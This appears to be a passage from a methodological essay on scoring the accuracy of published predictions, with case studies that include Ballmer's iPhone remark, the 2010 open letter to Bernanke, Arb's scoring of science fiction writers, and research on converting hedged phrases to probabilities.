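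Market commentators repeat themselves even more. Since 2022 CXO Advisory has counted 52 calls on the US stock market by the investor Jeremy Grantham. None was bullish, and 19% were right. CXO Advisory acknowledges that one person's successive forecasts often rest on the same information, so the real sample is smaller than the number of forecasts. Grantham's 52 calls are close to being one opinion, so they are weaker evidence of his judgment than 52 separate forecasts would be.

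### Campaign talk

Wolfson kept saying that Clinton would beat Obama until she had clearly lost, as anyone in his job would have. The students counted such claims as predictions. They apparently excluded John Kerry's statements about what the United States should do abroad, which they called normative judgments.

Campaign talk shouldn't be excluded just because nobody takes it for a sincere forecast. If Wolfson's six misses were all campaign talk, leaving them out would raise him from 11 right out of 18 to 11 out of 12. (The paper describes most of his 18 predictions as claims that Clinton would win, which is hard to reconcile with only six misses.) The students thought that Ed Rendell, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, was reciting partisan rhetoric too, but his party won and he got 15 out of 20 right. Coders who know the result may find it easier to see spin in the loser's predictions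 than in the winner's. They should decide which statements count before they look up what happened, and preferably someone else should look it up.

Luu dealt with advocacy by excluding the advocate entirely. He left out the writer John Zerzan, who seemed to him to be calling for a different society rather than predicting one. The same rule would exclude most of the politicians on the Sunday programs, although viewers hear their claims about the future alongside everyone else's.

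### The science fiction writers

Books are harder to work with than columns and transcripts, which have clear dates and usually one speaker. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, commissioned the research firm Arb to score the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and he wanted to test the common reply that nobody can foresee the distant future. He writes in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that he chose these three because they were famous for entertaining fiction, so nobody could say he had picked people known for being right.

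Arb collected 475 files of their books, essays and interviews, about a third of their nonfiction. It searched the text by pattern-matching and by hand, dropped predictions unrelated to technology, and had contractors help score the rest as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. The work took about eight weeks. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb generally gave them the average time horizon of the same author's dated ones. For example, it assigned the year 1997 to Clarke's 1960 prediction that "the time will certainly come" for surgeons to operate on patients a world away.

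Karnofsky's results cover predictions made at least 30 years ahead. The table shows how many were correct out of those that were clearly correct or incorrect.

| Writer | All predictions | Technology only | Difficult only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |

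The "technology only" filter leaves out claims about how technology would affect the economy or culture. Applying it raises Asimov's accuracy from below half to 73%. That figure also depends on how ambiguous predictions are scored, and it falls to 48% if his eight ambiguous technology predictions count as misses.

Karnofsky judged the record "fine" overall, though he admits there is no benchmark for a good hit rate on predictions like these. He also didn't ask Arb to record how confident the writers sounded, so nobody could calculate a Brier score from the results.

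It helps to read widely in someone's work before scoring their predictions. Karnofsky was impressed by Heinlein's prediction that people would probably still be looking for a cure for the common cold, until he found another passage in which Heinlein expected medicine to conquer the cold, cancer and tooth decay.

### Whose prediction it is

Arb excluded the three men's fiction, but nonfiction can also contain invented scenes and other people's opinions. Clarke's 1986 book *July 20, 2019* describes parts of the future as if they had already happened. It compares unstable atoms in a cell to "crazed teenagers in stolen stratocruisers on a Saturday night". Arb took a stratocruiser to be a flying car and recorded the comparison as a failed prediction.

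The same book discusses Showscan, a system for showing films at 60 frames a second, and reports that the filmmaker Douglas Trumbull was certain audiences would no longer be satisfied with ordinary film. Arb entered this under Clarke as a prediction that 60 frames a second would become dominant, and marked it ambiguous, though the forecast was Trumbull's. One misattributed claim can change a score based on a few predictions, though it hardly matters among several hundred. Parker got four of her six predictions right, and she would fall from 67% to 57% if a coder added an incorrect forecast that she had only quoted.

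### Safe claims

A testable prediction can still be too easy to show foresight. During a financial crisis, Brooks correctly predicted that "oversight [of the economy] will be put in place". This came from a column on the future of financial regulation that contained seven of his 19 predictions. All seven were correct, and they raise his accuracy from 50% to 68%. The students granted that some were easy but thought others showed foresight, so removing the whole column would be too harsh.

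Arb kept safe claims and rated every prediction's difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for something no trend pointed to. The table's "difficult" column includes only the 4s and 5s. Many of Heinlein's correct predictions were obvious, such as that there would be no time travel, and almost none remain when those are excluded. The difficulty ratings are judgments made decades later, but readers who disagree with them can recalculate the results, which they couldn't do if the coder had deleted the easy predictions.

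Share prices usually rise, so "stocks will go up" is a safe thing to say. CXO Advisory therefore judges each forecast against the market's normal return for the period, about 4% over six months. If a commentator is bullish for the next six months and the market rises by only 1%, the forecast counts as wrong.

### Several events in one sentence

In *July 20, 2019*, Clarke also predicted that by 2019 the descendants of factory robots would be working as undersea explorers, construction workers, crime fighters, inspectors of nuclear plants, cybernetic companions and astronauts. Arb's file gives five of these jobs a row each and marks four correct. The scorer marked the fifth, cybernetic companions, wrong, with the comment "Nah" and a link to the history of Aibo, Sony's robot dog.

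Clarke's score for this sentence depends on how a coder divides it. If the coder treats it as one claim that all the jobs would exist, it is false, and he scores 0 out of 1. CXO Advisory enters a partly correct forecast once as right and once as wrong, which would give him 1 out of 2. Arb's method, which separates the claims, gives 4 out of 5. When Spicer had a language model repeat part of Arb's work in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, some of the differences from Arb's results seemed to arise because the model grouped claims that Arb had separated.

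Splitting a sentence into separate predictions suits a list like Clarke's, whose items could come true independently. It favors writers who make lists, but giving the whole sentence a total weight of one would remove that advantage. Splitting does not suit a claim that one event will cause another. Someone who predicts that sanctions will bring down a government should not get half a point if the sanctions are imposed and the government survives.

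### Dropping the vague claims or keeping them

Maureen Dowd of the *New York Times* got nine of her eleven counted predictions right, the second-best score in the Hamilton study. But the students report that she mostly wrote about personalities and tended to make predictions that couldn't be measured, such as "Obama will never be at his best around Hillary", which they dropped. Her score may therefore describe only the small part of her predictions that could be checked. Dropping unmeasurable predictions also lets commentators improve their scores by being vague about anything difficult to predict.

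Keeping every statement avoids that, but the scorer then has to judge claims that can't be clearly marked right or wrong, so a vague writer's record consists largely of the scorer's opinions. Arb's file includes Clarke's remark that, with the military paying for robots, "we should start worrying about a higher level of values". The scorer called this "almost too vague to mean anything" but marked it correct, even though it is advice rather than a prediction. The scorer called Clarke's claim that television would remain the greatest source of lowest-common-denominator programming "essentially unfalsifiable" and marked it "ambiguous".

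Hedges cause a similar problem. George Will made 48 predictions, of which 18 were right, 14 were wrong and 16 were hedged. The students kept the hedges in the total but gave no points for them. He was right on 38% of all his predictions, or 56% of the 32 in which he took a side. Both figures are accurate, but either one alone would give a reader a poor idea of his record.

The simplest remedy is to publish both the number of claims a coder found and the number the coder could test. Suppose a columnist makes 40 claims about the future, ten are testable, and eight of those come true. Calling the columnist "80% accurate" is correct but misleading. A fuller account would report that 20% of the claims came true, 5% failed and 75% were too vague to check. Luu did something like this for individuals. He gave no percentage to the futurists Alvin Toffler and John Naisbitt because most of their predictions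 were too vague, and instead described in words how their general pictures of the future had turned out.

Graders can also keep vague forecasts but give them less weight. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues objected that the older *Guru Grades* rankings counted all forecasts equally. According to CXO Advisory, they gave less specific forecasts half the weight of more specific ones, and also gave less weight to short-term forecasts. This limits how much a vague forecast can distort the ranking, but a grader must still decide what event the forecast described and whether it happened.

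## Rewriting a vague event as a testable proposition

Working out which event a forecast described means choosing among the things its author could have meant. People who already know the outcome can easily choose the reading that makes the author look foolish, or the one that rescues him, without noticing what they are doing. It helps to take the steps in a fixed order and write down each choice:

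1. Quote the claim with the sentences around it.
2. List the terms that the author left undefined.
3. List the readings that a fair-minded person could defend.
4. Fix the quantity, threshold, place, deadline and source of evidence.
5. Decide the awkward cases in advance.
6. Try the result on people who don't know what happened.

### Ballmer and the iPhone

On April 30, 2007, two months before the iPhone went on sale, Microsoft's chief executive, Steve Ballmer, said in an on-stage interview that there was "no chance that the iPhone is going to get any significant market share". The remark now often appears in lists of bad predictions, including Fortune's *Dumb iPhone predictions* (2008).

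In the less famous sentences that followed, Ballmer allowed that Apple might make a lot of money. But of the 1.3 billion phones that people buy, he said, he would rather have Microsoft's software in 60%, 70% or 80% than have "2% or 3%, which is what Apple might get". These percentages are the best evidence of what he meant, but a recent retelling, TechRadar's *Quote of the day by former Microsoft CEO Steve Ballmer*, leaves them out and joins the famous line to remarks about Microsoft selling millions of phones and Apple selling none.

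Ballmer left "significant," "market" and "share" undefined, and "going to get" has no date. The share could be of phones sold, revenue or profit, and the market could be smartphones or all phones, in the United States or worldwide. But he conceded that Apple might make a lot of money, so he wasn't talking about profit, and his figure of 1.3 billion only makes sense as a count of all phones sold worldwide.

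Ballmer's prediction was easier to criticize on US market share. Park (2007) wrote in *In your face Steve Ballmer* that the iPhone had passed Microsoft's Windows Mobile in US share by the third quarter of that year. Shortform's *Superforecasting Summary*, a summary of Tetlock and Gardner's book, gives the iPhone's later share as 42% of American smartphones but only 6% of all mobile phones worldwide. The thresholds in the table are illustrative, since Ballmer named none.

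| Reading of "significant market share" | Sales figures | Ballmer was |
|---|---|---|
| More US sales than Windows Mobile phones | Apple ahead by late 2007 | Wrong |
| At least 10% of US smartphones | 42% | Wrong |
| At least 5% of all phones worldwide | 6% | Wrong |
| At least 10% of all phones worldwide | 6% | Right |

The context favors the two worldwide readings, which give opposite verdicts. Apple's 6% share was twice the top of the 2% to 3% that Ballmer said it "might" get. His guess was therefore too low, though he didn't present that range as a ceiling. Six percent of 1.3 billion phones a year is 78 million, which most manufacturers would call significant, but it is small next to the 60% to 80% that Ballmer wanted. He didn't specify a threshold in the interview, so the fairest course is to publish the verdict at both thresholds.

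For the 10% version, the proposition might read: "In no calendar year through 2012 will Apple sell 10% or more of the mobile phones sold worldwide, according to the annual figures of the research firm Gartner." The 2012 deadline is invented, but five years seems long enough for a new product to establish itself and short enough for Ballmer to have had it in mind. Apple's share kept growing for years, so a later deadline would make his prediction more likely to fail. Whoever picks the year should do so before looking up the sales.

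Most of the awkward cases involve counting. Research firms may count phones shipped to shops or phones bought by customers, and may include or exclude refurbished ones. They also revise their figures. The rewriter could specify that Gartner's first published figure for each year counts, and that a rival firm's figure replaces it if Gartner stops publishing. Such rules shouldn't require much research to apply. Metaculus rejects most questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, and it suggests moving intricate conditions into fine print as long as the headline still matches them.

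The last step is difficult with a claim this famous, because everyone knows that the iPhone succeeded. One way around this is to show some people the full quotation with the companies' names removed and ask what share would prove the speaker wrong. If most of them say 5%, a 10% threshold isn't faithful to the speaker. Other people see only the rewritten proposition and invented sales figures, some close to the threshold, and judge whether the proposition came true. If they disagree, the wording isn't clear enough. It is better still to start before the outcome is known, as Lehner and colleagues did when they had readers interpret three Stratfor forecasts for 2011 in March of that year.

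### A warning without a date

Ballmer gave no deadline either, but the omission mattered more in a letter that 24 economists, investors and writers sent in November 2010 to Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve. The Fed was planning to buy $600 billion of bonds to push down interest rates, a policy known as quantitative easing. In the Manhattan Institute's *An Open Letter to Ben Bernanke*, the signers wrote that the purchases would "risk currency debasement and inflation". They didn't say how much inflation, or by when.

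In September 2010, consumer prices were 1.1% higher than a year earlier, or 0.8% higher without food and energy, the smallest such increase since 1961 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Consumer Prices in September 2010*, 2010). If a rewriter defines "inflation" as a rise of more than 3% over twelve months, the signers were right within a year, because prices rose 3.5% from October 2010 to October 2011 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *CPI up 3.5 percent from October 2010 to October 2011*, 2011). They were wrong if the rewriter leaves out food and energy, because that figure was 2.1%. They were also wrong if the test is the rate at the end of 2014, when the Minneapolis Fed's president noted that inflation had been below the Fed's 2% target for more than 30 months (*Statement on Dissenting Vote at December 17, 2014 Meeting of the FOMC*, 2014). If there is no deadline, they were right again in 2022,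 when the annual rate reached 9.1% (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Consumer prices up 9.1 percent over the year ended June 2022*, 2022).

Some people claimed vindication in 2022. The New York Sun's editorial *Paul Singer's Warning of Hyperinflation* (2022) said that inflation "did erupt" in the end, and disclosed that two of the signers had once owned the paper and a third was married to its editor. But the editorial undercuts its own case, because Singer, the investor who organized the letter, was by then blaming loose monetary policy adopted at the height of the pandemic, about a decade after the purchases he had opposed in 2010. Counting the 2022 inflation as a success means ignoring the cause the signers named.

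Bloomberg News' *Fed Critics Say '10 Letter Warning Inflation Still Right* (2014) asked the signers about the letter four years later, and none of those who commented backed down. Niall Ferguson, a historian then at Harvard, defended the letter by pointing to a blog post in which he had told critics to note the word "risk" and "the absence of a date". Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, joked that clever forecasters "never give a number and a date". He then predicted, without giving a date, that inflation excluding food and energy would go above 2%, which it had already done in 2011. James Grant, who publishes a newsletter on interest rates, changed the meaning of inflation, saying there was plenty of it on Wall Street if not at the checkout counter.

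The most thoughtful defense came from Cliff Asness, who runs the investment firm AQR, in RealClearMarkets' *The Inflation Imputation* (2014). "We did not make a prediction," he wrote. He said the signers had warned of a risk, as someone might reasonably warn that an earthquake has become ten times more likely than usual but is still improbable. He thought that people who make a point of warning about a risk should admit some error when it doesn't happen, and he offered half an apology. He would consider the matter settled if monetary policy returned to normal, growth was strong, a normal number of people were finding jobs, and there was still no inflation. This is more than most of his co-signers offered, but it came four years late, and none of the conditions has a number or a date.

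Asness is right that a risk can be real and not materialize, but a probability would have protected him better than the word "risk" did. If he had given a 20% chance that inflation would exceed 5% by the end of 2015, and it did not, his Brier score would have been 0.04. A critic who had said 2% would have earned a better score, 0.0004, but Asness's forecast would not have looked foolish.

The economists Brad DeLong and Noah Smith turned the same worry into a bet on whether inflation would exceed 5% over any twelve-month period before a fixed date in 2015, as DeLong recounts in Equitable Growth's *Is U.S. at Immediate Risk of Becoming “Argentina”?* (2014). Smith took the "yes" side at 50 to 1, which makes sense for anyone who puts the chance above 1 in 51, or about 2%. DeLong thought he should have demanded odds ten times better. The bet was still not fully specified, because it excluded inflation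 during a "high-pressure labor market", a term somebody would have had to define if prices had taken off.

The signers also doubted that the purchases would promote employment, and no rewriting can make that claim testable. Unemployment fell from 9.8% to 6.1% over the next four years, but the signers can reply that it would have fallen anyway, and Asness made much the same point about both sides. A rewriter should separate a claim like this from the testable ones and mark it as untested.

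### Ambiguous, misaligned and dull propositions

Gil (2021), in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, sorts badly specified questions into ambiguous, misaligned and uncompelling ones. His example of ambiguity is a 2016 bet that by the end of 2021 a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured meat for under $100. The bet specified an event, a deadline and a price, but its terms were still unclear. One candidate was a company's test kitchen, which at first gave its food away, so the bettors had to ask whether it was a restaurant and whether it was selling anything. They also didn't know whether "by the end of 2021" meant at the end of that year or at any time before it. The arbiter they appointed was still uncertain after making his decision. The same ambiguity in "by" affects the Bernanke letter, since inflation exceeded 3% before the end of 2014 but was far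 below it when the year ended.

A misaligned proposition is clear but tests the wrong thing. People on the betting site Tradesports traded contracts on whether North Korea would launch a missile that left its airspace by a certain date. North Korea launched one, but the contract resolved as "no" because the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which declined to comment on national security grounds. Gil doesn't blame the people who wrote the rule, because the department was a sensible source to choose. Any source with its own reasons for keeping quiet carries this risk, which a rewriter can reduce by naming a second source or accepting a consensus of news reports.

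Misalignment can also arise after the question opens, if people can influence the answer. Gil recounts a market on how many times the rapper Soulja Boy would tweet in a week. The site calculated the number by subtracting one account total from another, so deleting tweets lowered it. During a live stream, somebody tipped him a few hundred dollars and promised more if he deleted tweets, which he did. At least one trader made $30,000. This is rarely a concern when rewriting old commentary, but it matters for anyone who publishes a proposition about a politician who can arrange the outcome.

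Gil calls a question "uncompelling" if it is too dull for unpaid forecasters to bother with. A proposition drawn from a published claim has the equivalent fault if it leaves out everything the author and his opponents disagreed about. For example, the Bernanke letter could be rewritten as "US prices will rise at some point in the next ten years." That proposition is clear, but it is nearly certain to come true, and Bernanke would have agreed with it.

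Reducing ambiguity tends to increase misalignment. A tight rule leaves an arbiter no room to correct a silly result, and Gil thinks some vagueness can be useful when a trusted person is available to resolve the question in its intended spirit. In a tournament, though, forecasters must then predict the arbiter as well as the event. This problem doesn't arise with an old newspaper column, because the columnist wasn't predicting an arbiter, but an arbiter who knows the outcome brings back the hindsight that the procedure is meant to exclude. That is one reason to give such decisions to a resolution council, a standing panel for disputed forecasts, rather than to the person who did the rewriting.

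If someone finds a flaw in the wording of a published claim after the outcome is known, it seems best to publish scores for both the old and new versions rather than quietly fix the wording. Readers can then see whether the correction changed the verdict. Gil lists running both versions side by side as an option for a live question, along with replacing or withdrawing it.

### Several propositions for one claim

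Some claims don't refer to a single event, even when read carefully in context. Metaculus gives the example "Will the US decline as a world power?" and suggests asking instead whether the United States will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's ranking of economies before 2050, whether the dollar will stop being the main reserve currency, and whether public debt will pass 200% of GDP. Each of these questions is clear, but their answers could easily support different conclusions about decline. A country could also lose first place without declining if a more populous one became richer.

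Tetlock calls this a tradeoff between rigor and relevance. Policymakers want to know how stable the eurozone is, but a tournament can ask only about measures such as the yield on Spanish bonds. Warren Hatch, chief executive of Good Judgment, a forecasting company that Tetlock co-founded, gives a business example in Luckbox's *Combining related forecasting questions into clusters can reveal bigger-picture insights*. A business wants to know what market conditions will be like after the pandemic. A forecaster can answer a question about the average US tariff on Chinese imports on January 31, 2022, but that answer by itself is of little use to most businesses.

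Tetlock's remedy is the question cluster, which combines many such small questions. To find out whether China will become more aggressive, he would ask whether it will try to block US naval forces in part of the western Pacific, whether its forces will clash with Japan's around disputed islands, whether it will move against the Philippines at the Second Thomas Shoal (a disputed reef), and what will happen to its defense spending and drone sales.

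The indicators need weights, and Tetlock would derive them from conditional questions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer thinks a pessimist and an optimist about China are equally likely to be right. The chance of a clash with Japan within a year is 20% if the pessimist is right and 5% if the optimist is right. A clash would multiply the odds on the pessimist's view by 0.20/0.05, or 4, raising its probability from 50% to 80%. A year without a clash would multiply the odds by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84, lowering the probability only to 46%. The multipliers for several indicators can be combined in the same way if, given either view, the indicators are independent of one another. Two clashes in the same crisis are not independent, so they count as closer to one piece of evidence than two.

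The political scientist Margaret Levi objected in Tetlock's class that each event might be a response to particular circumstances, and that several of them might not add up to a more aggressive China. Tetlock agreed, and claimed only that the answers would tip the debate one way or the other. A cluster of questions can do that, but it can't resolve a vague claim the way a sales figure can resolve Ballmer's, because the result depends on the multipliers, and the two camps may not agree on those either.

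He would therefore like the rivals to choose the indicators themselves. Ideally, columnists such as Thomas Friedman and Bret Stephens would nominate questions and say in advance how much each answer would change their minds. In a more ambitious version, supporters and opponents of austerity would each write ten or twenty questions that they expected to answer better than the other side. A camp would win by doing better on both sets of questions. As far as I know, no pair of prominent commentators has agreed to this.

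Tetlock also described a fallback, suggested by Drazen Prelec of MIT, for cases where nobody can define the term. Forecasters predict whether a panel of experts on Russia will judge, at the end of 2016, that the country has become more aggressive than it was in 2015. This question can be resolved without defining "aggressive", but it measures whether forecasters can anticipate expert opinion, which is useful only if the experts are good judges of the present.

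### Future indices

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, tried a similar idea with a public forecasting site called Foretell. In *Future Indices*, Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) started from scenarios for the next five years, which Axios summarized in *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020). In one, the United States and China remain in a tense economic and security balance. In another, the tension subsides while the AI industry grows worldwide. In the last, globalization breaks down and countries develop AI separately. The researchers linked these scenarios to measurable near-term questions and put the questions to Foretell's users.

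A forecast of one of these quantities means little without knowing what people would have expected anyway. CSET therefore compared the crowd's forecast with a projection from past data, made with a standard formula that gives recent figures more weight. If trade in some technology is projected to reach $15 billion and the crowd expects $12 billion, the gap is weak evidence for the scenario in which globalization breaks down. A forecast of $15 billion would suggest that the current trend will continue. This is a sensible way to find out which scenario a cluster supports, but it works only for quantities with past data.

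CSET reported in *Crowd Outperforms Projections from Historical Data in Early Results* that the crowd was beating projections from historical data. Some questions had stayed open during part of the period they covered, so forecasters may have seen some of the data, and CSET said it would close questions earlier in future. Even if the crowd forecast every small quantity accurately, those quantities could still be poor guides to which scenario was unfolding. Testing whether they are good guides would mean waiting for the scenarios to play out and repeating the exercise many times.

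Later researchers have tried to measure how informative a question would be before asking it. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI specialists and three highly skilled general forecasters about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. From these interviews they wrote 75 nearer-term questions whose answers would change the participants' minds, and estimated how informative each one was. This seems better than choosing whatever is easy to measure, though it depends on people knowing what would change their minds.

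A cluster of indicators suits claims about a trend, an intention or a general condition, but not predictions of a specific event. A commentator who predicted a war shouldn't get partial credit for rising defense budgets. A rewriter also shouldn't treat different interpretations of a prediction as indicators. Ballmer's two thresholds are competing interpretations of one statement, so pooling them as separate pieces of evidence would be a mistake.

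### Shared definitions

Writers of forecasting questions often spend hours defining terms that others have already defined. The AI Forecasting Dictionary, an open-source project released in a trial version in 2019, was meant to avoid this by collecting definitions that anyone could cite. For example, it defines a job as automatable once a machine can outperform the median employee after no more than six months' training, at up to 10,000 times the employee's cost. The entry lists elevator operators as automatable as of 2019, and ambulance drivers and epidemiologists as not yet automatable.

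People who used the dictionary were supposed to tag their forecasts with its version number, so that later improvements to a definition would not change what earlier forecasts meant. They could put a caret after any word they used in a different sense. Its makers also wanted one place to store solutions to awkward cases. One of their examples was a question about whether a government would nationalize an AI lab. If the United States took over General Motors in a financial crisis, the answer might become "yes" because the carmaker has a self-driving research division.

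A shared definition works well for new questions, especially when many people are writing about one subject, but it is riskier for old commentary. A columnist who writes that truck driving will be automated by 2030 almost certainly means that companies will find it worth doing. Under the dictionary's definition, she could be right even if the machine cost thousands of times as much as the driver. A rewriter should use a shared definition only if the author cited it or plainly meant the same thing. Otherwise, the rewriter should take the meaning from the author's own text.

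### Keeping the author's words

Professional forecasters complained to Lehner and colleagues that making a forecast precise loses meaning, and this complaint applies to all of the rewriting above. The Ballmer case partly supports them. He was comparing two business strategies, selling software to every manufacturer and selling an expensive phone, and a 10% threshold captures very little of that comparison.

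Lehner and colleagues responded by listing events in nearly their original wording, including ones that looked impossible to judge. Readers could decline to assign a probability, and outcome raters could answer that they didn't know. One claim, from a 2007 US intelligence estimate on Iraq, was that outside actors would not be "a major driver of violence". Nobody had defined a major driver. One of the two raters judged the claim false and the other didn't know, so the researchers accepted the first rater's verdict, since their rule was to accept any verdict that nobody contradicted. When one rater thought that Turkey had eliminated a Kurdish safe haven in northern Iraq and the other thought it had not, the researchers left the claim unscored.

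The method worked better than one might expect. For 236 of the 237 events, most readers were willing to give a probability. Based on the raters' judgments, 115 events were true and 72 were false, leaving 50, or about a fifth, without a verdict. Rewriting every claim to make it precise would have hidden these unresolved events. The researchers still supplied missing dates, as they had for Stratfor, and used January 2007 to July 2009 for the Iraq estimate.

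The drawback is that nobody knows exactly what the raters were judging. Two raters may agree that outside actors were not a major driver of violence but have different ideas of what "major" means, and a critic can't check their decision against a written rule. This matters less in a study of 237 events, where differences in individual judgment partly cancel out, than in a dispute over a single event.

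Anyone scoring a large body of published forecasts should probably keep the original wording, add only the missing dates, and use several raters. A journalist checking one famous claim needs to write down the threshold the event must meet and the source for checking it, and should preferably give the verdict under each plausible reading. If the forecaster is available, the rewriter should show her the rewritten proposition before the outcome is known and let her correct it. If she rejects every version that could turn out false, the scorer should record the claim as too vague to test.

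## Turning hedged words into probabilities

Even when a rewritten claim has a clear event, deadline and source, it usually still has a word like "likely" where the probability should be. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the CIA's plan to land an invasion force in Cuba had "a fair chance of success". They had put the odds at about 30%. Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote their report, expected people to take the phrase as "not too good". Kennedy took it as encouragement, and the landing at the Bay of Pigs failed. When the forecasting company Good Judgment asked people at a workshop what "fair chance" meant, answers ranged from 15% to 75%, with a median of 60%, double the Joint Chiefs' estimate.

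*There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, by the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski (2026), reports on an online quiz that asked people to put a number on each of 19 phrases. The table gives some of the results that Thimons (2026) calculated in *Tidy Tuesday* from the answers of 5,174 people. The last column leaves out the lowest tenth and the highest tenth of answers.

| Phrase | Median | Middle 80% of answers |
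|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95% | 90% to 99% |
| Likely | 75% | 60% to 85% |
| Realistic possibility | 60% | 25% to 80% |
| About even | 50% | 50% to 50% |
| Could happen | 40% | 15% to 60% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 5% to 30% |

People broadly agree on what phrases for near-certainty and even odds mean, and disagree most about "realistic possibility". British officials define that phrase as a 40% to 50% chance, but the typical study participant thought it meant something more probable. When a commentator calls an event a realistic possibility and it happens, the Brier score is 0.56 if the phrase meant 25% and 0.04 if it meant 80%.

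The participants were volunteers, mostly native English speakers and highly educated, so other people may read the phrases differently. More than half of the answers were multiples of ten, so a gap of five points between two phrases probably means little. Kucharski writes in *CAPphrase*, which describes the data and methods, that participants also compared phrases in pairs. They split almost evenly on whether "could happen" or "might happen" was more probable.

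A scorer can convert a hedged phrase to a single probability by looking it up in a fixed table, asking a panel of readers or asking the author. The scorer can also keep a range instead.

### Fixed tables

The Hamilton College students made their own dictionary, which rated predictive words from 1 (can't happen) to 5 (will happen). When they came across a new word, each student rated it, and they used the average. Donaldson and colleagues report that most of the words were in place by the time the students had coded two people. A table like this gives a word the same rating no matter who uses it, and a critic who disagrees with a rating can change it and recalculate.

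The students' main score made little use of the ratings, though. A commentator gained a point for leaning the right way, lost one for leaning the wrong way and got nothing for a hedge. Paul Krugman had 15 right, one wrong and one hedged, so he scored (15 − 1)/17 × 10, or 8.2 out of 10. Under this rule, a wrong "probably" loses as much as a wrong "certainly". Treating the five ratings as probabilities of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 would have allowed a Brier score, which gives a penalty of 0.56 for the wrong "probably" and 1 for the wrong "certainly".

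Governments and scientific bodies also publish tables, but their definitions differ. In the US intelligence agencies' table, "likely" means 55% to 80%, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses it for anything above 66%. Either table is a reasonable guide to what an author meant if the author was following it, but newspaper columnists don't follow any table. Even readers of official reports seldom consult one. In one online survey that offered a link to the table, people clicked it about one time in eight.

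A table that matches words to numbers can work well inside an organization. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, studied six years of reports by 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government. In the internal versions, each unconditional forecast had one of nine values beside it, from 0/10 to 10/10. "Very unlikely" was 1/10 and "almost certain" was 9/10. The finished reports left the numbers out, so officials saw only the words.

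The researchers could score 1,514 of these forecasts, which had an average Brier score of 0.074. Giving the events' overall frequency as the forecast every time would have scored 0.24. The analysts were on the right side of even odds 94% of the time, and their main fault was underconfidence. When the researchers changed every 75% to 90% and every 90% to 100%, with similar changes to the other steps, the average gap between probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. They advise other agencies to study their own forecasts before copying this correction.

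A later study by the same two researchers, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2018), started from 3,622 forecasts and translated the wording of 2,013 of them into numbers. Those forecasts were also well calibrated and underconfident.

Mandel and Barnes found that their Canadian analysts' forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, against about 20% for the best forecasters in Tetlock's long study of experts. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, worried that the two results weren't comparable. Tetlock wrote his questions so that several answers were plausible, whereas the analysts forecast whatever their reports happened to cover, some of which may have been easier to predict.

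For anyone scoring commentary, the more important difference is who assigned the numbers. The Canadian numbers came from the division that wrote the reports, so they are good evidence of what its analysts meant. An outsider who applies the same table to a newspaper column is guessing what the columnist meant.

### A panel of readers

In the inferred probability method of Lehner and colleagues, several people read the whole document. The researchers copied out the events that each document forecast without conditions and gave readers this list with the document. Each reader wrote down the probability that the text conveyed, regardless of her own beliefs. The researchers then averaged the answers. Other people, who had not seen the documents, judged what had happened.

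They tried the method on nine forecasts by Stratfor, three by the defense publisher Jane's and two declassified US intelligence estimates. These contained 237 events. The readers were six employees of MITRE, a nonprofit research organization that works for the US government, and three of them read all fourteen documents. Most had worked for years in intelligence or policy, because the researchers wanted people who resembled the documents' serious readers.

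Readers can assign probabilities to sentences that no table covers. The 2007 estimate on Iraq reported that Arab groups in Kirkuk "continue to resist violently" what they saw as Kurdish encroachment. The sentence has no probability word, but the three readers gave 0.90, 0.90 and 0.85 that the resistance would go on. They disagreed about the statement that Turkey was "determined to eliminate" a Kurdish safe haven in northern Iraq, giving 0.70, 0.30 and 0.50. That statement describes Turkey's intention, and readers had to judge for themselves whether Turkey would succeed.

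The average for Turkey is 0.50, which looks like a forecast of even odds, although only one reader gave that number. In a later study, *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) suggested that the average fairly reflects the text if the readings are close together, but that the text didn't make a meaningful forecast if they are far apart. That seems right, but a scorer should decide how far apart is too far before seeing the readings.

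The readers agreed fairly well. Three readers gave a number for 201 of the events, and the intraclass correlation among them was 0.702. This measure is 1 when readers give identical numbers and close to 0 when their numbers for the same event are no more alike than their numbers for different events. The average of three readings is more reliable than any single one, with a reliability of (3 × 0.702)/(1 + 2 × 0.702), or about 0.88, by a standard formula. When all six people read the two intelligence estimates, the correlation was a little lower, at 0.623.

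Some readers consistently gave higher probabilities than others. One averaged 0.711 across the documents and another 0.619. If an event happens, a forecast of 0.711 scores 0.08 and a forecast of 0.619 scores 0.15. If it doesn't, they score 0.51 and 0.38. Two commentators could get different scores for identical wording if different people read them, so the same panel should read all the commentators being compared.

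### Testing for hindsight

Most readers of old forecasts know how events turned out. Someone who knows that a war broke out may read "a serious risk of war" as 80%, but might have read it as 40% if there had been no war. That would make forecasters look more accurate than they were, because events that happened would get higher probabilities than events that didn't.

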